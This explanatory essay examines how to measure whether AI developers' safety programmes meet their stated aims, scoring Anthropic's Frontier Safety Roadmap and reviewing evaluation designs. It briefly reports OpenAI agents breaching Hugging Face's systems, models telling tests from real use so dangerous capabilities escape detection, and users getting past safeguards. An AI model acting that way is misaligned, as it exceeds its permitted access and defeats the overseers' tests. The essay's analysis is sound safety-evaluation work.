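# How Often AI Developers' Safety Programmes Achieve Their Stated Aims, and How to Measure It

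## What counts as a safety programme, a stated aim and a success

A safety programme is an organised effort within a company or other institution to reduce a named kind of harm, with resources and people responsible for the work. Companies that develop the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, run such programmes and publicly state their purpose. A stated aim is what a company says, on a known date, that its programme will do or bring about, for example "We will test every model for biological risk before release". A company can achieve its stated aims without making anyone safer.

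### What the programmes consist of

Developers usually test a new model before release. Staff run evaluations, which are standard sets of tasks that measure what the model can do, and red-teaming exercises, in which people play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from it. If they find that the model can do something dangerous, the company adds safeguards against misuse. It trains the model to refuse, puts automatic filters (classifiers) on what users type and what the model answers, and closes the accounts of people it catches. It also has to guard the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters.

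Alignment research focuses more on the model than on its users. Researchers try to make the model do what its developers intend, and look for signs that it doesn't. Companies also monitor the models their own employees use, often before the public has access. Most publish a "system card" with each major release, which describes how they tested the model and what they found.

The mix of safety programmes changes quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI has since restructured its research systems to cut training off from the live internet, and it monitors all internal use of models with access to tools. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

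### Frontier safety frameworks

Many of these programmes are based on a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do when they reach set capability levels. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have followed and that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on the idea.

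*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update written for governments, lists the elements that frameworks have in common: evaluations, capability thresholds, security for the model weights, and mitigations, which range from restricted access to a halt in development. An if-then rule connects these elements by requiring a particular response from the company if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold.

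Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic commits to maintaining classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, continual red-teaming and several security controls. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. Such rules can apply even when a developer is unsure whether a model meets the threshold. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological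 weapon.

The frameworks differ considerably in what they require. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the full report that followed the update, compared twelve of them as they stood at the end of 2025. Most covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. But a "high" rating under Meta's framework meant that the company would not release the model, while the same rating under Microsoft's meant further review and mitigations. Hardly any of the frameworks quantify the risk the company will accept, although regulators and operators in aviation and nuclear power do this.

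A framework is also only a document, whereas the programme is the staff, computers and tests. A company may have a careful framework but a minimal programme, or the reverse.

### The chain from inputs to the final aim

A standard tool for evaluating public health campaigns is the logic model, a diagram of how a programme's resources are supposed to produce results. *Logic Model Basics* (2008), a brief from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes a chain from inputs to activities, outputs, outcomes and finally the programme's overall goal.

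An AI developer's inputs are mainly staff and computing power, and they can be large. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Activities are what people do with these inputs, such as running a test or training a classifier. Outputs are the direct products of activities, such as a finished test report or a working classifier, and Columbia University's *the logic model template* says they should be countable. Outcomes are changes in the outside world, in this case fewer successful misuses. The final aim is that no catastrophe happens.

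A CDC checklist distinguishes a programme's outputs, or "what" it does, from its outcomes, the "so what". This distinction matters for AI developers because a company can produce an output such as a report or a classifier largely by deciding to, while an outcome such as less misuse also depends on attackers, customers and rival companies.

This example follows an invented company with the aim above, "we will test every model for biological risk before release", through each step of the chain.

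The company hires eight biologists and sets aside the computing time, so the inputs are in place. Then it moves the launch of a minor update two weeks earlier, while the team is busy with the flagship model, and releases the update untested, so the activity fails despite the funding.

Suppose instead that the team tests every model in time. The company has then kept the literal terms of its promise, which was only to run tests. But the test reports may still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go undetected. They add that testers who find no risk have not shown that the risk is low, particularly if they had little time or limited access to the model.

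Suppose a report correctly concludes that a new model could help a novice to grow a pathogen, and the company builds a good classifier to block such requests. Users may still get round the classifier. In tests that Bengio and colleagues cite in the 2025 update, skilled attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. Alternatively, the company might read the report and release the model without any classifier, because its aim never mentioned acting on the results. The update also cites an analysis by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management. Few of them systematically examined whether the controls they had documented matched what happened in the real world.

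Finally, even if the classifier holds and misuse of this company's model drops almost to nothing, somebody who wants a weapon can turn to another developer's model. Anthropic gives a version of this problem as its reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. It says the overall risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do, so one careful company cannot reduce it to an acceptable level alone.

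Achieving the final aim does not prove that the earlier steps in the chain succeeded either. A year may pass without a biological catastrophe because nobody tried to cause one, in which case the eight biologists' work did not contribute to the result.

### Delivery, effect and three other terms

*Delivery* is whether the organisation did what it said it would do, by the date it gave. The invented company delivered if it released five models this year and tested all five beforehand.

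*Effect* is whether the programme made harm or risk lower than it would otherwise have been. If users extracted dangerous instructions from the model 12 times in a year, and would have done so 30 times without the classifier, the effect was 18 fewer extractions.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the programme, which in that example is 30 misuses. The company's logs record the 12 misuses that did happen, or at least those it detected, but nobody can observe the 30. That figure has to come from a comparison or an argument, and most disputes about a programme's effect are about it.

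A *base rate* is the share of past cases of a given kind that succeeded, used as a starting estimate for a new case. If developers had made 40 dated promises to test models before release and had kept 28, the base rate for the next such promise would be 70%.

The *reference class* is the set of past cases from which the base rate comes. Add to those 40 promises another 60 to publish reports, of which companies kept 24, and the base rate for the enlarged class falls to 52%. (All these figures are invented.)

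*CDC Program Evaluation Framework, 2024* (Kidder, Fierro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between process, outcome and impact evaluations. A process evaluation checks how a programme runs against its plan. An outcome evaluation measures whether the intended result occurred, but it cannot show that the programme caused it. An impact evaluation compares outcomes with and without the programme. Suppose an AI company promises to halve the number of successful misuses of its model, and the number halves. The company has kept its promise, but the programme's effect on that number may be close to zero if the attackers simply moved to a rival's model that was easier to abuse.

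Judging a safety programme means comparing what happens with a counterfactual in which the same model exists without the programme. Some developers already use a different counterfactual, a world without the model, when they judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Low marginal risk doesn't show that a safety programme works, because a model could add very little risk even if the programme around it did nothing.

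### Why there is no single success rate

Nobody can calculate what share of safety programmes succeed without first deciding which programmes and aims to count, when to judge them and who should judge them. Each of these choices can change the figure a lot.

The number of safety programmes depends on what counts as one. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025. Sixteen developers signed a commitment at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one. At least 20 had published transparency reports under a G7 process, and more than two dozen companies had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An assessor who counts only published frameworks leaves out any company that promised one and never wrote it, which biases the sample towards companies that kept their promise.

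The aims inside a single programme vary just as much. Anthropic separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to commit to alone. It also keeps a public roadmap of goals it describes as "not hard commitments". In April 2026 it announced that it had achieved two of these goals, which were to launch a set of exploratory research projects and to complete an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. In the chain, the launch is an activity and the report is an output. A success rate calculated from goals like these would measure delivery but give almost no information about misuse.

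A safety programme may be too young to judge by its results. Kidder and colleagues advise evaluators who arrive before the intended outcomes could have occurred to look at how the programme is being run instead, and according to CDC's *Step 2*, most of the intended results can be expected only from programmes that have been running for an extended period. The oldest frontier safety framework is barely three years old. A programme's aims can also change. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023. Until February 2026, it committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same, but the version that took effect that month dropped the commitment. Assessors therefore need a rule for aims that a company withdraws.

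The last question is who judges whether a programme has succeeded. Anthropic grades its own roadmap, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, can now request an outside review of its risk reports. Outsiders without access can grade only what a company has written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades frameworks criterion by criterion, and gives one of them 0% both for stating its risk tolerance in numbers and for consulting the public or regulators about it. Those marks assess the document but don't show what the company's staff do. Outsiders with access can see more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give four independent evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems.

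People judging the same events can still disagree about how to interpret them. In the week of that agreement, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI presents the same breach as the occasion when it strengthened its safeguards. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Bonta's is about harm that occurred and OpenAI's is about what the company did next.

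Anyone who wants a defensible number for a particular programme therefore has to take several steps in order. The first is to turn each aim into a test that the company can pass or fail. The second is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the programme, and the third is to account for harms so rare that a year without one proves little. The next steps are to find base rates from organisational change, corporate pledges and other industries' safety programmes, and then to examine AI developers' own short record. The last step is to decide whether a rate from another field can be applied to an AI developer, and how much to adjust it.

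## Turning a stated aim into a test that can be passed or failed

To score an aim, an assessor saves its text with the date, splits it into parts small enough to judge one at a time, and writes down what evidence would settle each part. The assessor then fixes a scoring rule, finds a second person to score independently, and states the denominator, the full list of aims that the final percentage covers. Everything except the scoring should happen before the results are known, because people who already know how an aim turned out tend to interpret its wording to match the result.

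Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a good test case because the company attaches dates to its goals and keeps the old versions. Anthropic released the roadmap with its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The goals cover security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, and the company describes them as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" (quoted in Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*). When Anthropic completes a goal or changes it substantially, it moves the old text to an archive page, *Previous goals*.

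### Save the text and the date

Companies edit their web pages, so an assessor needs a copy of every version and the date it appeared. In June 2026, Anthropic's roadmap page gave 15 September as the deadline for the first phase of a security project. The company had meant 30 September and corrected the error on 29 July. It says it finished the work on 30 September. An assessor who had kept only the June page would score the project as fifteen days late, while one who relied on the archive, which has only the intended date, would not know that the company had published a different one.

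The test also needs a starting date, which should be the day outsiders could first read the aim. The archive marks the first goals "as set on" 19 February, but Anthropic announced them on 24 February, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Five days hardly matter for a goal due in 2027, but two of these goals were due on 1 April, only 36 days after publication.

### Split the aim into parts

Many aims contain several promises with different deadlines. One of Anthropic's goals due on 1 April was an internal report on data retention (how long the company keeps customers' conversations with its models). Anthropic also promised that, within six weeks of finishing the report, it would either publish a new goal on the subject or announce that it wouldn't. It finished the report on 29 March and announced on 5 May that it would set no new goal, so it kept both promises. But the archive has only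 one status line for the whole goal, "Completed May 5, 2026", and anyone who compared that date with the 1 April target would wrongly score the goal 34 days late.

The text of this goal also contradicts itself. In the opening paragraph, the company promised new roadmap goals based on the analysis, but the details below allowed it to set none. A scorer has to choose which passage to apply. The more specific one is usually better, provided the scorer records the conflict.

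An aim that can be met in two ways may be almost impossible to miss. Anthropic aims to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on how policymakers could target the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to. It would fail only if it published neither by then, so the score should record which one it published.

The hardest goal to split concerns Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. The goal has at least five parts:

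- keep the public version in step with the one used in training;
- run an oversight process on a representative sample of training data;
- assess how new models behave and publish the findings;
- use interpretability, which means methods for examining a model's internal workings, in those assessments;
- "thoroughly" red-team the company's arguments that its models are aligned, probably by testing the assessments on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

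A scorer can decide most of these, but can't decide "thoroughly" unless someone says beforehand how many exercises would be enough. Vague wording like this is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concluded that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller frameworks recently published by five large developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

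Splitting can also flatter a company. If an aim has four easy parts and one hard one, a company that does only the easy ones scores 80%. The remedy is to report two scores, one for the parts and one for the whole aim, which passes only if every part does. On Anthropic's own account it did three of the five parts of the Constitution goal as planned, so it scores 60% on parts and fails the whole. (Researchers who scored companies on their commitments to the White House used a rubric of 30 indicators.)

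### Decide what evidence would settle each part

For each part, the assessor names the document, measurement or event that would count, and who must be able to see it. This choice can decide whether a goal is recorded as met on time. Anthropic undertook to share a set of ambitious policy proposals by 1 July 2026, and later wrote in its update log that it considered its Advanced AI Framework to fulfil the goal. The company published the framework on 10 June, three weeks early, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. An assessor who went by the log entry, dated 8 July, would record the goal as met a week late.

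That settles the date but not the content. The goal was to propose ways of managing the industry's risks "globally". Anthropic (2026) wrote the framework primarily for the US federal government, but added that many of its principles apply more broadly and that other governments should adapt it. *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls the framework a roadmap for governing increasingly capable systems. An assessor can now answer yes or no only if they wrote down in February what "globally" required, because anyone defining the word in July is deciding how generous to be.

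Anthropic specified its red-teaming goal much better. The company runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, or ways of getting past its filters. In February it committed to building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed all the bounty's participants combined. The method had to work on the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The company would judge success through a report on whether its internal findings were more substantial in aggregate than the bounty's.

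Anthropic completed this goal on 6 October 2026. It compared an automated system with the bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifier, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in one. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

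A careful scorer would still have queries. The goal covered chemical weapons too, but the comparison the company described used only its biological weapons classifiers. The February text didn't include the 24 pairs or a rule for deciding who had won each one. Eight questions put to three related classifiers are also weaker evidence than 24 unrelated tests. The company could answer all of these queries with data, and it plans to publish a longer account.

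At other times outsiders have to take the company's word. Anthropic's data-retention report is internal, so nobody outside the company can check it. The roadmap is redacted, and only full-time staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete text. For the Constitution goal, however, Anthropic said its evidence would appear in system cards and Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on the company's experience with adversarially designed training, so readers can form some view of how thorough that work was.

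The usual mistake at this step is to treat a company's announcement as proof that it did what it announced. Assessors can avoid this by recording beside each score whether it depends on something outsiders can inspect or on the company's own statement.

### Fix the scoring rule

Six statuses cover nearly every case. An aim is *met* if the company completed every part by the first date it set, and *late* if it did so after that date. It is *revised* if the company changed the date or the content before the date passed, and *missed* if the date passed with some part undone. It is *withdrawn* if the company dropped it, replaced it or stopped reporting on it before anyone could judge it. It is *unverifiable* if the evidence needed to judge it is unavailable.

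Withdrawn aims are the easiest to lose, since a company that has dropped an aim rarely reminds anyone of the date. Many companies' climate targets for 2020 vanished from view like this. Suppose a company set 20 aims, met ten, missed four and withdrew six. Leaving out the withdrawn aims gives a success rate of 71% (ten of 14), and keeping them gives 50%. (These figures are invented.)

Withdrawing a promise doesn't show what a company will do next. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause training under certain conditions, yet in November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

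The rule also has to cover goals retired after their deadline. Anthropic's Constitution goal was due on 1 October, and the company retired it on 19 October. It acknowledged that it had red-teamed its alignment arguments less extensively than intended and no longer ran the oversight process routinely. The goal should therefore be scored as missed, not withdrawn. If retirement after the deadline counted as withdrawal, any company could reclassify its misses as withdrawals by retiring the goals late.

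Small ambiguities matter as well. Anthropic aimed to start one to three long-range security projects, which it calls "moonshots", by 1 April. It later wrote that it had completed the goal "by April 2nd", which could mean that it met the deadline or missed it by a day. A stated grace period, such as three days, would settle the matter, but only if the assessor adopted it before looking at the result.

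### The roadmap's record so far

Anthropic made the two security projects it started in April into separate goals. One is a small-scale trial of how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and restricted connections. Phase 1 was an inventory of the components needed and a first analysis of costs and timelines. The other is a prototype of inference verification, which checks that a model's output came from a particular set of weights. This would make it easier to catch an attacker who secretly altered or replaced the model.

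The table lists every goal Anthropic has put on the roadmap, including successors, as of its 19 October 2026 update. The confidence levels come from the archive, which covers only former goals, so goals that are still open have a dash.

| Goal | First target date | Stated confidence | Later changes | Company's account | Score against the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start long-range security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Two projects became new goals on 2 April | Completed by 2 April | Met, or late by a day |
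| Data-retention report | 1 April 2026 | High | No successor goal, as announced on 5 May | Report completed 29 March | Met |
| High-security environment, Phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | None stated | Postponed on 5 May to 30 September | Broadly achieved | Revised |
| Policy roadmap | 1 July 2026 | None stated | Two new policy goals on 19 October | Completed by 8 July | Met on date; "globally" open to dispute |
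| Inference-verification prototype | 30 September 2026 | None stated | Renamed from "provable inference" | Broadly achieved in full | Met |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate; high for assessments without interpretability | Update rule reworded on 10 July | Retired 19 October | Missed |
| Internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | None | Completed 6 October 2026 | Finished early; not yet due |
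| Automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | – | None logged | Open | Not yet due |
| "Eyes on everything" monitoring of internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | – | None logged | Open | Not yet due |
| "Leveling up" security across the board | 1 July 2027 | – | Two areas added on 19 October | Open | Not yet due |
| Policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | – | Set on 19 October | Open | Not yet due |
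| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | – | Set on 19 October | Open | Not yet due |

Six goals had passed their first target dates by 19 October. The company says it achieved five of them (83%), at least broadly.

The rate is lower if a goal passes only when it is complete by the first date set. From the update log alone, two of the six goals clearly pass (the data-retention report and the prototype), two fail (the Constitution goal and Phase 1), and two are uncertain by a few days (the project launch and the policy roadmap). The publication date of the Advanced AI Framework shows that the policy roadmap also passes. The project launch depends on a single day in April, so the rate is 67% if it passes and 50% if it fails.

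In late November the latest update in the log was still the one from 19 October, and no other goal is due before 15 December. With only six goals, changing one score moves the rate by 17 percentage points, so the difference between 50% and 67% means little.

Anthropic has so far completed both goals in which it stated high confidence, one of them possibly a day late. Of the two in which it stated at least partly moderate confidence, it finished one early and retired the other. If it keeps stating its confidence, preferably as a percentage, assessors will eventually have enough goals to check whether those rated "high" succeed more often than those rated "moderate".

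### Have two people score separately

One person's scores may reflect their temperament as much as the company's conduct. Two people should therefore score independently, using the same saved text and the same rule, and report how often their scores matched before they resolved any differences.

Suppose a lenient scorer passes four of the six expired goals, and a strict one passes only two, because the strict scorer treats "by April 2nd" as late and a framework written for Washington as less than global. They agree on four goals out of six, or 67%. But two people who scored at random, one passing four in six and the other two in six, would also agree fairly often. Both would pass a goal with probability 4/6 × 2/6, and both would fail it with probability 2/6 × 4/6, which adds up to 44%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

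kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.667 − 0.444) ÷ (1 − 0.444) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.40 is poor support for a published score. Raw agreement is especially misleading when a company passes nearly every test, because two careless scorers who mark every test as passed will agree completely.

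This step fails if the scorers confer before scoring, or if they publish only the result they settled on. It also fails, less visibly, if both work for the company or both are its critics, because they may then make the same mistake. The disagreements are worth publishing because here they would show two pieces of wording that Anthropic could tighten in its next goals.

### State the denominator

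Anthropic has finished the red-teaming goal and published the result, but counting it now would inflate the success rate. It would raise the strict score from three of six to four of seven while leaving out three other goals from the February list that are still open, two of which have the same deadline of 1 January 2027. A developer can meet a goal before its deadline but can't miss it until the deadline has passed, so counting early successes while leaving out unfinished goals makes the rate too high for as long as any goals remain open.

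Counting only finished goals can greatly overstate a company's success rate. Suppose a company sets ten goals due by 1 January and will eventually achieve five. If it has finished three by October, an assessor who counts only finished goals will report three out of three, although the final figure will be five out of ten.

One way to avoid this is to count each goal from its due date, whatever has happened to it. The red-teaming goal, automated attack investigations and the monitoring goal would then all enter the count on 1 January 2027. This rule is fair but slow, and in the early months it favours modest goals. The first two goals due on Anthropic's roadmap were to start some projects and to write a report, and the company was highly confident of meeting both.

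The other way is to follow every goal from its starting date and keep all of them in the denominator. Anthropic's February list had eight goals. By 19 October, the company had by its own account completed four, including red-teaming, and retired one, while three remained open. The final completion rate for the February goals must lie between four in eight, if the company completes none of the open goals, and seven in eight, if it completes them all. Under the strict first-date rule, the lower limit falls to three in eight because of the doubt about 1 April. The resulting range of 38% to 88% is wide, but it includes the early success and also allows for the goals that might still fail.

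Newer goals have had less time to be completed, so an assessor should compare goals at the same age, for instance by the share completed six months after publication. Withdrawn goals should stay in the total and count as not completed. An assessor who dropped them when they were withdrawn would be assuming that the company would have finished them as often as it finished the rest.

Three of the six expired goals (the launch, Phase 1 and the prototype) are successive goals in one line of security work. An assessor can count them separately or together, but has to say which.

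### When the company changes the goal

Anthropic postponed Phase 1 on 5 May, ten days before the deadline, saying it wanted to use the same resources for its broad programme of security improvements, which it expected to bring greater safety benefits. It also said early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it was more optimistic and planned to run some of its systems in isolated environments soon. It had given little attention to the physical security controls in the original plan, also prioritising other work over them.

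Anthropic set no new data-retention goal because it already had a major project under way and thought another public deadline wouldn't speed up the work. Work of this kind continued. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a scheme that lets business customers store their own logs, with a phased rollout planned for the autumn.

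The Constitution goal changed twice. In February, Anthropic promised to update the public document within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it reworded this to start the 90 days when a model trained on the new version is deployed. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it also makes the 90 days start later, because a new version has to be written before a model can be trained on it and deployed. When Anthropic retired the goal in October, it said that the oversight process had found nothing its existing reviews weren't already catching, and that a recent re-run had again flagged nothing. It is now reconsidering which alignment goals would be most effective. For now it has kept only the 90-day rule, and the roadmap has no dated goal for alignment.

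Some changes made the roadmap more demanding. In October, Anthropic added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform to its 2027 security goal, because it is building more of its own infrastructure. It is harder to tell whether renaming the inference project made the roadmap more or less demanding. Anthropic argues that "provable inference" suggested a narrower approach than it needs, but a check may also be easier to build than a proof. Technical readers can start with "Progress on provable inference for large language models", a write-up listed on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page.

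There is a good case for allowing such changes. A goal reflects what people knew when they set it, and a company that keeps running a useless check to protect its score wastes the time of staff who could be reducing risk. Punishing every revision would also encourage companies to set vague or easy goals. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the new policy, thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

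thezvi himself disagrees. He argues that a company pays a price for walking back a promise even when it has a strong reason, because other people relied on it. In a companion post, thezvi calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and says that so much flexibility requires readers to trust the company. Anthropic has said it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't carry it out. The trouble is that outsiders usually can't tell this from a change of mind, and the explanation for postponing Phase 1 contained both a new doubt about feasibility and a decision to use the resources elsewhere.

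An assessor can score fairly without settling this argument by scoring each goal against both its first version and its latest one, and publishing both results with the company's reasons. The roadmap scores three or four out of six against the first versions, and five out of six on the company's account of the latest ones. The difference comes from Phase 1 and possibly the project launch. Readers who find the reasons for postponing Phase 1 convincing can use the higher figure.

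### Who did the grading, and what the goals measure

Both figures depend on Anthropic's own grading. Of the five goals it says it achieved, outsiders can fully inspect the product of only one, the policy framework. Some information about the prototype is public, but the other three rest on the company's statements. A scorer who insisted on public evidence would have to mark the data-retention report as unverifiable, although it is one of the clearest passes on the company's account. Anthropic accepts the general point in its Advanced AI Framework, which tells governments that "self-assessment is not enough" when developers evaluate their models for catastrophic risks. Internal checks are often missing from the industry's documents too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, seven of the twelve providers scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

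Most of the goals are also outputs or activities rather than outcomes, and none of the six expired goals required a reduction in successful misuse, theft or sabotage. The inference project came closest to an outcome, since the company began signing its internal model traffic and caught one rare, harmless fault.

The Constitution goal did mention an outcome. Anthropic wrote that it wanted egregious violations of the Constitution that Claude itself could detect to be rare in real use or to require an explicit jailbreak. But it described this as a long-term goal that might need further progress, and gave no date for it.

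## Finding out whether a programme caused the improvement

If successful misuses of a model drop by a third in the year after a safety programme starts, an assessor still has to find out whether the programme caused the drop. Older industries often don't answer this question. *Effectiveness of Occupational Safety and Health interventions* (Vitrano and Micheli, 2024) reports that organisations rarely monitor whether their workplace safety measures are effective, and often assume they are because they consider the effect too difficult to measure.

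### Other reasons why harm falls

Companies tend to start safety programmes after a bad year, when incidents would usually fall anyway. Suppose a site that averages 10 incidents a year starts a programme after a year with 16. If it has 10 the next year, incidents have fallen by 37.5%, but the site has only returned to its usual level. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because an unusually high count is partly due to bad luck, which usually doesn't recur the next year.

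Such years are fairly common. If incidents happen independently at a steady average of 10 a year, a site will have 16 or more in about one year in twenty. A company with 100 such sites would see about five of them reach 16 each year, even if none had become more dangerous. If it sent a safety team to those five, their incidents would probably fall by more than a third whatever the team did. To allow for this, the company could compare the new figure with the average of several earlier years or, better, with the figures from sites that had an equally bad year and got no programme.

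Harm may also have been falling before the programme began. Suppose there are 20, 18, 16 and 14 incidents in four successive years, then a programme starts and there are 12 in the fifth. That is 29% below the earlier average of 17, but it is also what we would expect if the earlier trend had continued. Averaging the earlier years guards against regression to the mean, but it makes it easier to credit the programme with a decline that was already under way. A trend can also hide a success. If attackers are improving quickly, misuse of a model may rise even in a year when the safeguards prevented much of it.

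An improvement may also come from other changes made at the same time. OpenAI introduced several safeguards after the Hugging Face breach. If its agents cause fewer breaches in 2027, we won't be able to tell from the count alone which safeguard was responsible, or whether the newer models simply behave better. Because the safeguards followed an exceptionally bad event, some improvement was likely anyway.

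Finally, organisations that volunteer for a programme often differ from those that don't. If the twelve AI developers with published safety frameworks turn out to have fewer serious incidents than other developers, the reason may be that careful companies are more likely to write frameworks. Selection can also distort results within a single organisation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a Dutch hospital that required its surgeons to use a safety checklist. Staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Compared with before the checklist, the odds of dying were about a quarter as high for those patients, but 57% higher for patients whose checklist was left blank. Staff may have skipped the checklist when a patient was already in danger, and the researchers attribute much of the pattern to selection.

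### The designs, from strongest to weakest

Each of the following designs estimates what would have happened without the programme by comparing the programme with something else. They differ in how much an assessor has to assume for the comparison to be fair.

In a randomised trial, chance decides which people, sites or accounts get the programme, and the assessor compares harm in the two groups. If the groups are large, bad years, existing trends and enthusiasts will be spread about evenly between them. The assessor still has to assume that the programme doesn't affect the group without it, and that harm is equally likely to be detected in both groups. The analysis should count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who ignored the programme, because dropping them reintroduces selection bias.

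In a staggered introduction, every site eventually gets the programme, in random order. The assessor compares sites that already have it with sites still waiting, and compares each site with its own earlier results. This suits programmes that an organisation intends to give everyone but can't start everywhere at once. Data collected after sites get the programme mostly come from later dates than data collected before, so the assessor has to adjust for anything else that changed over time. With only a handful of sites, the result depends heavily on that adjustment.

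A controlled before-and-after study has no random assignment. It compares the change in a group with the programme to the change in a similar group without it, a calculation known as difference-in-differences:

effect = (programme group after − programme group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose a company adds a safeguard to product A, and successful misuses of that product fall from 40 to 24 per million conversations. Over the same period, they fall from 60 to 48 in product B, which has no new safeguard. The estimated effect is (24 − 40) − (48 − 60) = −4. By this estimate, the safeguard prevented 4 misuses per million, and the other 12 would have disappeared anyway.

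This calculation assumes that, without the safeguard, misuse would have fallen by the same number in both products. It might instead have fallen by the same proportion. Product B's rate fell by 20%, and the same percentage fall would have taken product A from 40 to 32, which doubles the estimated effect to 8. An analyst should choose between these assumptions before seeing the results, and should check that the two products' misuse rates were moving in parallel before the safeguard was introduced.

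An interrupted time series uses many measurements of one group before and after the programme starts. The analyst extends the earlier trend and checks whether the later figures depart from it. For the site with 20, 18, 16 and 14 incidents, the trend predicts 12, which matches the actual figure, so the estimated effect is zero. This design accounts for an existing trend and, if the series is long enough, for a single bad year. It assumes that nothing else affecting the figures changed when the programme started.

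The weakest design is the before-and-after study, which compares one figure from before the programme with one from after. The difference measures the programme's effect only if the figure would have stayed the same without it.

### The surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) produced a 19-item checklist for surgical teams to go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries with a simple before-and-after study. The complication rate fell from 11.0% among 3,733 patients before the checklist to 7.0% among 3,955 patients afterwards, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

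The researchers decided against randomising operating rooms because they expected the checklist to spread between rooms. They kept the study under a year so that a long-term trend was unlikely to explain such a large fall, and the result held when they left out any one hospital. But they required each hospital to have a local project leader and the support of its management, so the study only included hospitals that were willing to take part in the project.

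Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital, staff already carried out all six for 94% of patients, and that share didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Something else must have improved there, unless the fall was luck. It could have been the team briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, or the Hawthorne effect, in which people perform better because they know someone is studying them. The results were similar whether or not an observer was in the room, which is evidence against the Hawthorne effect but doesn't exclude it, since staff knew about the project either way.

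A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Nearly all of them adopted one between 2008 and 2010. At 101 hospitals, Urbach and colleagues compared 109,341 procedures before adoption with 106,370 afterwards. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

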